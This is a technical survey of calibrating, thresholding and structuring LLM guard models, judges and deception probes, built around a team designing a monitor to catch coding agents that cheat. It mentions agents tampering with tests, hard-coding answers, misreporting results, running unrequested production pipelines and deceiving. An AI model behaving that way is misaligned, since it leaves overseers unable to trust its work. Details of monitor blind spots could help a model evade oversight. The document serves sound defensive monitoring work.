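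*On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) measured the calibration error of nine guard models on 12 benchmarks. WildGuard had the lowest average error on prompts, at 14.4%, and MD-Judge had the lowest on responses, at 11.4%. The error varied greatly between datasets. On prompts, WildGuard's ranged from 4.4% to 33.8%, and the original Llama Guard's from 9.0% to 68.1%. Most of the guard models were overconfident, and several gave most of their verdicts with more than 90% confidence.

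The researchers then tried three corrections that need no retraining. Temperature scaling divides every log-odds by the same number. Dividing by 2, for example, turns a log-odds of 4 into 2, which lowers the score from 0.98 to 0.88. Contextual calibration estimates a guard's bias toward one label from its output on an empty input, such as a single space, and rescales its scores to remove that bias. Batch calibration estimates the bias from the guard's average output on a batch of unlabelled inputs. The table shows the calibration error averaged over the guards.

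| Correction | Prompts, six guards | Responses, nine guards |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21.1% | 21.3% |
| Temperature scaling | 20.5% | 19.8% |
| Contextual calibration | 21.5% | 26.4% |
| Batch calibration | 25.7% | 21.4% |

Contextual calibration reduced the error on prompts for five of the six guards, but raised WildGuard's from 14.4% to 24.1%. Batch calibration made all six worse on prompts. Liu and colleagues suspect that this is because the share of unsafe items differs between datasets. On SimpleSafetyTests, where every prompt is unsafe, batch calibration raised WildGuard's error from 4.4% to 25.2%. The method treats a guard as biased if it calls nearly everything in a batch unsafe, even when those labels are correct.

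Temperature scaling may have done so little because the researchers chose the temperature on one dataset and applied it to all the others. Hu (2026), in *Safety-Flag*, pooled seven safety benchmarks, chose a temperature for each model on half of the items and tested it on the other half. The calibration error of six general-purpose models fell by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0. These were different models from the guards, but the contrast suggests temperature scaling works much better when the data used to fit it resemble the test data.

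Temperature scaling can't correct a shift caused by a change in the share of bad cases, because it leaves the order of the scores and every verdict at a threshold of 0.5 unchanged. In Hu's tests, Llama 3.1 8B flagged 85% of harmless content and OLMo 2 7B missed 54% of harmful content, and scaling changed neither rate. A change in the share adds a constant to the log-odds, so the correction has to include a constant too. Platt scaling fits both a multiplier and a constant, but the fitted values depend on the data. After Platt scaling, the compliance probe's error was 2.3% within a domain and 15.6% across domains.

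A model can also rank examples better while its calibration gets worse. Messoudi and Mansar fine-tuned a 0.8-billion-parameter model on about 10,000 examples from seven datasets. On a test of whether Stack Overflow posts were relevant to a query, its AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.81, but its calibration error also rose, from 5% to 16%. A team that judged the mixture by calibration alone would have rejected it despite the better ranking.

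### Thresholds that keep to a risk budget

Messoudi and Mansar also compared ways to set a threshold for a system that must allow or block every input without human review. They limited the share of harmful inputs among those the system allows, for example to 10%. The naive rule treats the scores as accurate probabilities and allows every input that scores below 0.10. The empirical rule uses a labelled calibration set to find the threshold that blocks the fewest harmless inputs while staying within the limit.

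A third method, Learn Then Test, demands stronger evidence. It starts with a threshold that allows few inputs and moves on to looser ones. At each threshold it counts the $N$ calibration cases that the system would allow and the $K$ bad ones among them. It then computes the probability of seeing so few bad cases if the true risk were exactly at the budget $\alpha$:

$$p = \sum_{k=0}^{K}\binom{N}{k}\alpha^k(1-\alpha)^{N-k}$$

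Learn Then Test accepts the threshold if $p$ is at most 0.10 and stops at the first failure. With a budget of 10% and 100 allowed cases, the empirical rule accepts a threshold with up to 10 bad cases. Learn Then Test accepts one with at most five, because six would make $p$ about 0.12.

The researchers applied all three rules to 47 combinations of model and dataset, with six budgets each.

| Rule | Settings with a measurable test risk | Over budget | Average excess |
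|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 250 | 42.0% | 7.1 points |
| Empirical | 209 | 51.7% | 1.2 points |
| Learn Then Test | 153 | 7.8% | 0.1 points |

The empirical rule goes over budget about half the time because it chooses a threshold that barely passes on one sample, and a second sample is about as likely to come out higher as lower. But it goes over by only a little, while the naive rule once went over by 73 points. Learn Then Test is reliable, but in exchange it often finds no acceptable threshold. With a 5% budget, it found one for only 10 of the 47 combinations.

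Small calibration sets cause some of these failures. Even if none of the allowed cases are bad, the method needs 45 of them to accept a 5% budget and 230 to accept a 1% budget. The guarantee also holds only if the calibration cases come from the same distribution as the cases in use.

For a cheating monitor, the team should limit the false alarm rate or the miss rate instead of the share of cheating among unflagged transcripts. If one transcript in 1,000 contains cheating, a monitor could keep that share below 1% without flagging anything. The team can use the same binomial test for either rate.

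### Severity scores for coding agents

A monitor can also return a severity score and let its user choose the threshold. Apollo Research's *Evaluating LLM Calibration for Coding-Agent Monitoring* (2026) describes how 16 language models scored 2,904 coding-agent transcripts on a scale from 1 to 10. The researchers had inserted failures such as leaked credentials and unauthorised deletions into real sessions. They measured ranking by rank correlation with reference scores, and calibration by the average distance from those scores.

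Two transcripts show that changing the threshold can correct one judge's errors but not another's. In the first, an agent whose task was to fix a bug and write tests also ran a full production pipeline, which made changes that were hard to reverse. The reference score was 8. In the second, an agent committed a website token that was public by design, and the reference score was 2. Claude Opus 4.8 gave these transcripts 5 and 3, while GPT-5.5 gave both a 7. With a threshold of 7, Opus flags neither and GPT-5.5 flags both. Lowering the threshold to 5 makes Opus flag only the first transcript, but no threshold can separate the two for GPT-5.5 because it gave them the same score.

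Over the whole test, the two models were much closer than this pair suggests. Opus 4.8 had the highest rank correlation of any single model, 0.90, and GPT-5.5 matched its calibration with a slightly lower correlation. Averaging scores from different developers' models improved both measures more than running one model several times. Repeated runs cancel a model's random variation but not its tendency to score high or low. Averaging several models also gives scores between whole numbers, which allows a finer choice of threshold.

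The reference scores came from a pipeline of language models that were told which failure the researchers had inserted. Apollo Research checked 100 of the scores by hand and agreed with 99, but the pipeline may still share biases with the models it graded. Only 45 transcripts had the top score of 10, so the results provide little evidence about the worst failures.

### When one transcript in 1,000 contains cheating

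Test sets usually contain a much higher proportion of bad cases than real use does, which makes a monitor's flags look more reliable than they are. Suppose the team's agents produce 100,000 transcripts, and 100 of them contain cheating. A monitor with 90% detection and a 2% false alarm rate flags 90 of the cheating transcripts and 1,998 of the 99,900 honest ones, so about 4% of its 2,088 flags are correct. In a test set with equal numbers of cheating and honest transcripts, about 98% of its flags would be correct.

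For half of the flags to be correct at the same detection rate, the false alarm rate would have to fall to 0.09%. Rates that low are hard to measure, because by the binomial test above, the team would need 2,302 honest transcripts with no false alarms to show that the rate is below 0.1%.

Rare events can also change which model is preferable. Hu compares moderators by their expected cost per item:

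$$\text{cost} = (1-\pi)\times\text{false alarm rate} + \pi\lambda\times\text{miss rate}$$

$\pi$ is the share of items in use that are harmful, and $\lambda$ is how many times worse a miss is than a false alarm. OLMo 2 7B had a false alarm rate of 10% and a miss rate of 54%, against 19% and 9% for Qwen2.5-32B. If half the items are harmful and both errors are equally bad, Qwen's total error, weighted by $\lambda$, is less than half of OLMo's. If one item in 1,000 is harmful, OLMo has the lower weighted error unless a miss is at least 190 times as bad as a false alarm. These figures are for the models' default verdicts, and Qwen with a higher threshold might do better than either model does by default.

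If a miss is $\lambda$ times as bad as a false alarm, the monitor should flag a transcript when the probability of cheating exceeds $1/(1+\lambda)$, which is about 0.02 for $\lambda = 50$. Scores calibrated on a balanced training set first need to be corrected for the class ratio in use. If one transcript in 1,000 involves cheating, the actual odds of cheating are the odds implied by the score divided by 999. The threshold on the uncorrected score is therefore at odds of 999/50, or a score of about 0.95. An uncorrected score of 0.99 corresponds to only a 9% chance of cheating.

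### Choosing the threshold on transcripts that resemble use

The team should set the threshold after training is finished, on transcripts that it hasn't used for training or for choosing between models. It needs many honest transcripts from the agents it will monitor, and a random sample from ordinary use is good enough. If one run in 1,000 involves cheating, a sample of 3,000 contains about three such runs, and the team can look for them by reading the highest-scoring transcripts. Any it misses will have low scores and hardly affect the threshold.

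Next, the team works out how many false alarms its reviewers can handle. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) treats this limit as a fixed budget and maximises detection within it. If the agents produce 1,000 transcripts a day and reviewers can read 20 flagged ones, the budget is about 2%. The team starts with a high threshold and lowers it as long as the binomial test supports a false alarm rate below 2%. With 3,000 honest transcripts, the team can accept at most 49 false alarms, fewer than the 60 that would equal 2%.

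It then measures the miss rate at this threshold on a separate set of cheating transcripts, including as many unprompted cases as it can find. To judge the auxiliary data, it sets a threshold for the target-only monitor in the same way and compares the two miss rates. Both monitors are allowed the same false alarm rate, so if the one trained on the mixture clearly misses more cheating, the added data did harm that a new threshold can't fix.

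The team should also test the threshold on honest transcripts from another project or agent. *Beyond AUROC* (2026) proposes a similar check for jailbreak detectors, which compares the false alarm rate on a second harmless dataset with the intended rate. A threshold can behave very differently on new data. In *UniGuard*'s example, a guard decides cases automatically when it is confident enough and refers the rest. With a confidence threshold chosen so that it would decide at least 80% of cases, it decided only 34–42% on three unfamiliar benchmarks. If the false alarm rate varies a lot between projects, the team can set a threshold for each.

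Every retrained monitor needs a new threshold, even if its AUROC hasn't changed. *When to Assist and What to Suggest* (2026) compares six small models that decide when an assistant should offer a hint. The threshold that gave a 2% false alarm rate varied more than threefold between them, and one model lost 28 points of F1 when it ran at another model's threshold.

Between retrainings, the team can watch the share of transcripts the monitor flags, which requires no labels. When cheating is this rare, nearly all flags are false alarms, so a rise from 2% to 5% most likely means the honest transcripts have changed. Reviewers should read a sample of the new flags to rule out a real increase in cheating before the team raises the threshold.

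## Choosing between one shared model and several specialists

An agent can cheat by tampering with tests, hard-coding answers or misreporting its results. A team could train one monitor to catch all of these, or a specialist for each. The same choice comes up for judges that score several criteria and guard models that screen for many categories of harm.

### Four ways to divide the work

| Option | Training data | Cost of judging one case | Main risk |
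|---|---|---|---|
| One shared model | All tasks pooled | One model | Tasks interfere |
| Specialists with a router | Enough for each task separately | Router plus one or more specialists | The wrong specialist reads the case |
| Merged specialists | Enough for each task separately | One model | Averaging weakens the best specialist |
| Broad training, then a short final stage | Pooled data plus some target examples | One model | The model gets worse at other tasks |

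A router chooses which specialist handles each case. The specialists can be LoRA adapters on one base model, so eight of them take much less memory to store than eight full models.

Routing errors can cancel the benefit of specialising. Suppose a specialist is right on 90% of its own kind of case and 60% of other kinds, while a shared model is right on 85% of everything. If the router picks the right specialist with probability $r$, the specialists do better only when

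$$0.90\,r + 0.60\,(1-r) > 0.85$$

which requires $r$ to be above 83%. Some routers can also dismiss a case as harmless without consulting any specialist. A bad case that the router dismisses is a certain miss, so if all its errors on bad cases were of this kind, the 0.60 would become 0 and the router would have to be right 94% of the time.

A builder doesn't need a router if every specialist reads every case. *Scaling Articulated Rationales for MLLM-based Recommendation* (2026) describes six specialists that each score one quality of the reasons given for a recommendation, and a "senior reviewer" model that combines their reports. This design runs seven models on each case. The senior reviewer also trains on human reports but receives the specialists' reports once deployed, so it isn't trained to handle the specialists' mistakes.

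### Eight specialists against one shared rubric judge

In a July 2026 study of 99,952 examples in which judges applied written rubrics, eight specialist LoRA judges scored 10.05 points lower than one shared judge. The study also measured coverage, the share of cases a judge can decide by itself while keeping its error rate on them within a limit. With a 5% limit, coverage was 24.44% for the shared judge and 5.43% for the specialists. Out of 10,000 cases, people would have to review about 7,560 with the shared judge and 9,460 with the specialists.

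Dividing 99,952 examples among eight judges leaves an average of about 12,500 each. If all the rubrics require much the same skill, such as checking a response against a written criterion, each specialist trains on only about an eighth of the relevant examples. The 10-point gap therefore reflects both the loss of data and any benefit of training on a narrower task.

A shared judge may beat specialists because it trains on more examples or because its examples are more varied. To find out which, a builder can train a shared judge on a random eighth of the pooled data, so that it sees as many examples as one specialist. If this judge does no better than the specialists, the amount of data explains the gap, and specialists might catch up as the team collects more. If it still beats them, variety in the training data is useful in itself.

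### Probes matched to a type of deception

*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) makes a better case for specialists. It studies probes that detect deception in Gemma 2 9B. The researchers trained each probe by giving the model a factual statement under two system prompts, one asking for honesty and one for deception. The probe learned to tell from the activations which prompt the model had received. The default pair asks the model to pretend to be an honest or a deceptive person. The researchers also had Claude write pairs for 16 types of deception, including concealment, bluffing and lying under pressure.

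They tested the probes on ten datasets:

| Probe | Basis for choosing it | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Default prompts | Earlier work | 0.689 |
| Best single probe | 150 examples from three of the datasets | 0.721 |
| Best type-specific probe for each dataset | Test results on that dataset | 0.797 |

A universal probe scored 0.032 higher than the default, and probes matched to each dataset scored 0.108 higher. The 0.108 gain is an upper limit, because the researchers chose the best probe for each dataset after seeing the test results. Nearly a third of that gain came from one dataset of lies told under pressure, where the default probe scored 0.374, worse than guessing, and the best probe scored 0.697.

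Natarajan and colleagues tested whether a builder could choose the right probe in advance. They split each dataset in half and picked the best probe on one half. That probe was also the best on the other half 45% of the time, compared with about 6% by chance. They then generated a synthetic dataset for each type of deception. The probe matching that type beat the default on 12 of the 16 synthetic datasets and ranked in the top three on eight, compared with three expected by chance. This suggests that knowing the type of deception helps, but it doesn't show how much of the 0.108 would remain on the original datasets.

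The split-half method needs labelled examples of the target behaviour, and a builder who has those can train on them directly. When the researchers trained probes on 80% of each dataset and tested them on the rest, the AUROC was at least 0.993 on nine of the ten. Some of that performance may come from clues specific to each dataset, but the best type-specific probes averaged only 0.797. Matching by type is therefore most useful when the builder knows what kind of deception to expect but has no examples of it.

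If the type of deception is unknown, the builder could run all 16 probes, which takes little computation, and raise a flag when any of them fires. This would produce more false alarms. If each probe had a false alarm rate of 1% and their errors were independent, the combined rate would be 1 − 0.99¹⁶, or about 15%. To keep the combined rate at 1%, each probe would need a threshold strict enough for a rate of 0.06%, and would miss more deception. The actual increase in false alarms would be smaller, because many of the probes give similar scores. Six of them, including those for evasion, forgery and white lies, had an average correlation of about 0.85.

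### Routing threats to specialist guards

*Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* tests specialists combined with a router. The researchers trained five 0.6-billion-parameter guards, one for each group of harms, on the relabelled GuardZoo data. The router selects the groups that a conversation may involve, or none if it looks safe. The chosen specialists report specific categories, and the system combines their answers.

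The table compares the specialists with single guards trained on all the categories, using the average F1 over the categories in each group.

| Group | Specialist, 0.6B | Single guard, 0.6B | Specialist, 8B | Single guard, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent safety | 94.4 | 80.6 | 93.6 | 83.1 |
| Cybersecurity | 83.7 | 80.6 | 83.7 | 81.4 |
| Physical harm | 78.6 | 73.1 | 80.3 | 78.3 |
| Social risks | 70.7 | 68.9 | 71.8 | 74.2 |
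| Non-violent misconduct | 81.5 | 82.6 | 83.3 | 82.8 |

Agent safety gained by far the most from having its own specialist. It concerns what an agent does with its tools and permissions, so its rules have little in common with those for hateful or sexual text. Averaged over the five groups, the specialists' lead over the shared model shrank from 4.6 points at 0.6 billion parameters to 2.6 at 8 billion. A larger model can apparently learn several sets of rules better than a smaller one.

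Most of this lead disappeared when a router had to choose the specialists. The routed systems below all use the same five small specialists. "Unsafe" is the F1 for telling unsafe content from safe, and "categories" is the average F1 for naming the kinds of harm.

| System | Unsafe | Categories |
|---|---|---|
| Single guard, 0.6B | 89.8 | 62.7 |
| Specialists, 0.6B router | 88.7 | 67.8 |
| Single guard, 8B | 91.3 | 70.5 |
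| Specialists, 8B router | 91.5 | 71.0 |
| Specialists, nearest-neighbour router | 71.5 | 48.6 |

With the 8B router, the specialists were only half a point better than the single 8B guard at naming categories, and the routed system needs the small specialists in addition to a router as large as that guard. With the 0.6B router, the system named categories much better than a single 0.6B guard but was slightly worse at detecting unsafe content. Compared with the 8B router, the nearest-neighbour router, which copies the routes of similar training examples, scored 22 points lower on categories, and the best of the three other simple routers scored 12 points lower.

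Another experiment replaced the specialists with five guards that each covered every category and differed only in their random seeds. When a small router chose two of these guards for each conversation, they got slightly better category scores than the specialists did. The specialists scored higher only with a 4B router. Some of the benefit at small sizes may therefore come from having several models rather than dividing the harms among them.

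On the two data sources left out of training, the routed system's unsafe F1 was 66.3, compared with 36.9 for the single 8B Qwen guard. Llama Guard reached 66.1 without routing, so a different base model made almost as much difference. The specialists can't explain the improvement over the Qwen guard by themselves, because they only receive what the router sends them. The router must have flagged unsafe content that the single guard missed, perhaps because choosing among five broad groups generalises better than naming 15 categories.

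Specialists can make it easier to cover a new kind of threat. The researchers introduced the five groups one at a time, training a new specialist for each and leaving the old ones unchanged. They updated the router with a 20% sample of the data from all the groups. This preserved performance better than fine-tuning a single guard on each new group in turn. Retraining on a sample of old data is the usual remedy for forgetting, so the comparison unfairly favours the routed system if the single guard didn't get a similar sample. A builder should try that remedy on the single guard before deciding that a new threat requires a routed system.

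### Merging judges across languages

A router can be very simple when the type of case is obvious, as with languages. In *Cross-Lingual Auto Evaluation for Assessing Multilingual LLMs*, Doddapaneni, Khan and colleagues (2024) trained 8-billion-parameter Llama judges to score responses from 1 to 5 in six languages. They had GPT-4o translate the same 100,000 training examples into each language. They compared a separate judge for each language, one judge trained jointly on all six, and a merged judge that averages the separate judges' weights. All three approaches used the same total computing time.

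The table gives weighted kappa, which measures agreement with the reference scores beyond what chance would produce. The second column averages the scores of the five judges trained on other languages.

| Test language | Own-language judge | Other five judges, average | Merged | Joint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.77 | 0.70 |
| German | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| Hindi | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.69 |
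| Urdu | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.67 |
| Bengali | 0.74 | 0.63 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Telugu | 0.69 | 0.59 | 0.64 | 0.68 |

Merging beat joint training in every language except Telugu. The merged judge matched or beat the separate judge in French and German but did worse in Bengali and Telugu, for which language models usually have less training text. The second column suggests that the difference depends on how well judges trained on other languages already handled the language being tested. They were good at French, so averaging their weights with the French judge's did no harm, but they were poor at Telugu and made up five sixths of the average. A team that merges specialists can check this beforehand by testing each specialist on the others' tasks.

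The merged judge's average of 0.72 does not show its 5-point loss in Telugu, so a builder should check the worst language as well as the average. Telugu may be a special case, since about 20% of its examples exceeded the judge's input limit. The six training sets were translations of the same examples, so a separate judge lost little by training on only one of them. Specialists in different tasks would usually lose more. In Prometheus 2, merging also beat joint training, although the specialists differed in format rather than language.

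### A short final stage on the target task

Training a model on many tasks and then briefly on the target task keeps the benefit of the pooled data and still fits the final model to the target. Vu, Krishna and colleagues (2024), in *Foundational Autoraters*, built a judge called FLAMe this way. They collected 5.3 million human judgements from 102 tasks, converted them to one text format with written instructions for each task, and trained a 24-billion-parameter model for 30,000 steps. They then trained it on about 400 more examples (50 steps of eight), drawn equally from four preference datasets covering chat, reasoning and safety.

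The average score on RewardBench rose from 86.0 to 87.8, entirely because of two of its four parts:

| RewardBench part | After broad training | After 50 more steps |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 94.7 | 92.2 |
| Hard chat | 66.2 | 75.7 |
| Safety | 88.5 | 89.6 |
| Reasoning | 94.7 | 93.8 |

The broad training had already included all four datasets, so the extra steps mainly changed how much influence those datasets had. Scores rose on four of the 11 other benchmarks and fell on seven. Most of the changes were small, but accuracy at predicting which continuation of a text people prefer fell from 69.9% to 57.5%. The published scores on that benchmark are all consistent with a test of 113 examples. If that is the test's size, the judge got 14 fewer right, a drop of about two standard errors.

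Vu and colleagues also tried to improve the mixture. They took a partly trained model, trained a copy on each task alone for up to 3,000 steps, and rated the effect on each part of RewardBench from harmful to helpful. They then trained a fresh model for 5,000 steps on a mixture that favoured the helpful tasks. It scored 87.0 with about a twenty-fifth of the training examples. But the ratings required up to 306,000 training steps, ten times as many as the original training, though running them on a smaller model would take less compute. RewardBench has no development set, so the researchers rated the tasks on the same benchmark they used to report results, which probably inflates the score. Siboni and Rostami's transfer map also identifies helpful tasks, but by testing them in combination instead of one at a time.

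Newer work also reports gains from a small final stage of training. In *JudgePanel*, Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter judge on about 8,500 examples of several models discussing which of two chatbot responses was better. They then adapted it to each of four benchmarks by training a LoRA adapter on 200–500 labelled examples from related datasets.

| Benchmark | After broad training | After adaptation |
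|---|---|---|
| JudgeBench | 74.5 | 77.9 |
| RewardBench | 91.3 | 93.3 |
| RM-Bench | 87.5 | 90.0 |
| PPE | 45.6 | 46.7 |

An adapter leaves the broadly trained weights unchanged, so the builder can switch it off for other tasks and avoid losses like FLAMe's. Qian and colleagues kept only examples on which the panel of models reached the correct verdict, but a monitor might most need the examples the panel got wrong.

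A few hundred labels don't always help. *Opening LLM Judges* (2026) gives judges the same 256 human labels on different benchmarks. Fine-tuning with LoRA raised the score on LLMBar from 0.437 to 0.881, but brought no improvement on JudgeBench, where response length gives no hint about quality. The starting score on LLMBar was below the 0.5 expected from guessing between two responses, so the judge was probably following a misleading cue. A small number of labels can be enough to correct that, but they can't supply a missing ability, such as checking a difficult proof. The fine-tuned judge may also have learned a cue that works only on LLMBar, so a builder who sees such a large gain should test the judge on another source.

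### Why the results disagree

Differences in how much training data each specialist lost explain much of the disagreement. The rubric specialists each had an eighth of the examples on average. The specialists that did well had more. Each language judge trained on a translation of the full training set, and the deception probes all trained on the same facts with different prompts. The specialist guards also trained on other groups' harms, as cases where they should report nothing. No study varied the data per specialist while holding everything else fixed, so this explanation is an inference from very different experiments.

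Conflict between tasks favors specialists, which gain most when a shared model would have to learn incompatible rules, as with agent safety and hate speech. Rubrics may conflict very little if they all involve checking a response against a written criterion. Model size also matters because a larger shared model can hold more rules at once. The guard results are the only direct evidence of this here, and the effect varied between groups. For non-violent misconduct, for example, the specialist did worse than the single guard at 0.6 billion parameters but slightly better at 8 billion.

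The type of case must also be known when the model is in use. A program can identify Telugu text almost perfectly, but nobody can label a transcript "concealment" without first finding the deception. The decision table combines these conditions.

| Situation | Try first | Test that could change the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Few examples of each type, similar rules | One shared model | Compare it with a target-only model |
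| Pooled data and a few hundred target examples | Broad training, then a short final stage | Measure the target task and any other task the model must keep |
| Plenty of data for each type, and the type is obvious | Separate specialists with a fixed rule for choosing | Compare them with a shared model on each type |
| Conflicting rules, and the type is not obvious | One larger shared model | Add specialists and a trained router, and count routing errors as errors |
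| Good specialists exist, but only one model can run | Merged weights | Check the worst type, not just the average |
| Known type of deception, no labelled examples | A probe matched to that type | Check its false alarms on ordinary honest outputs |

Specialists that are much smaller than the shared model can be worth using even when they are no more accurate, because they may need less compute. *TinyJudge* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses a group of small specialist judges to train models on instructions that no program can check, and reports a threefold speedup in total training time.

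The team building the cheating monitor should start with one model. Splitting its 2,000 transcripts among four specialists, one for each kind of cheating, would leave only 500 for each, and the team couldn't tell which specialist to use before a transcript was read. The team can train the model on whichever auxiliary data passed the earlier tests, then finish with a short stage on its own transcripts, using validation transcripts to decide when to stop. It should compare the result with the target-only monitor, and also with a model trained jointly on the same data to find out whether the order of training helps.

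If the finished monitor still misses one kind of cheating, such as false reports of test results, the team could add a specialist for that kind and run it on every transcript. This needs no router, but the two models' combined false alarms have to stay within the team's limit. If the limit is 2%, the team might allow the main monitor 1.5% and the specialist 0.5%. The specialist is worth keeping only if the pair catches more cheating than the main monitor would alone at a 2% false alarm rate.
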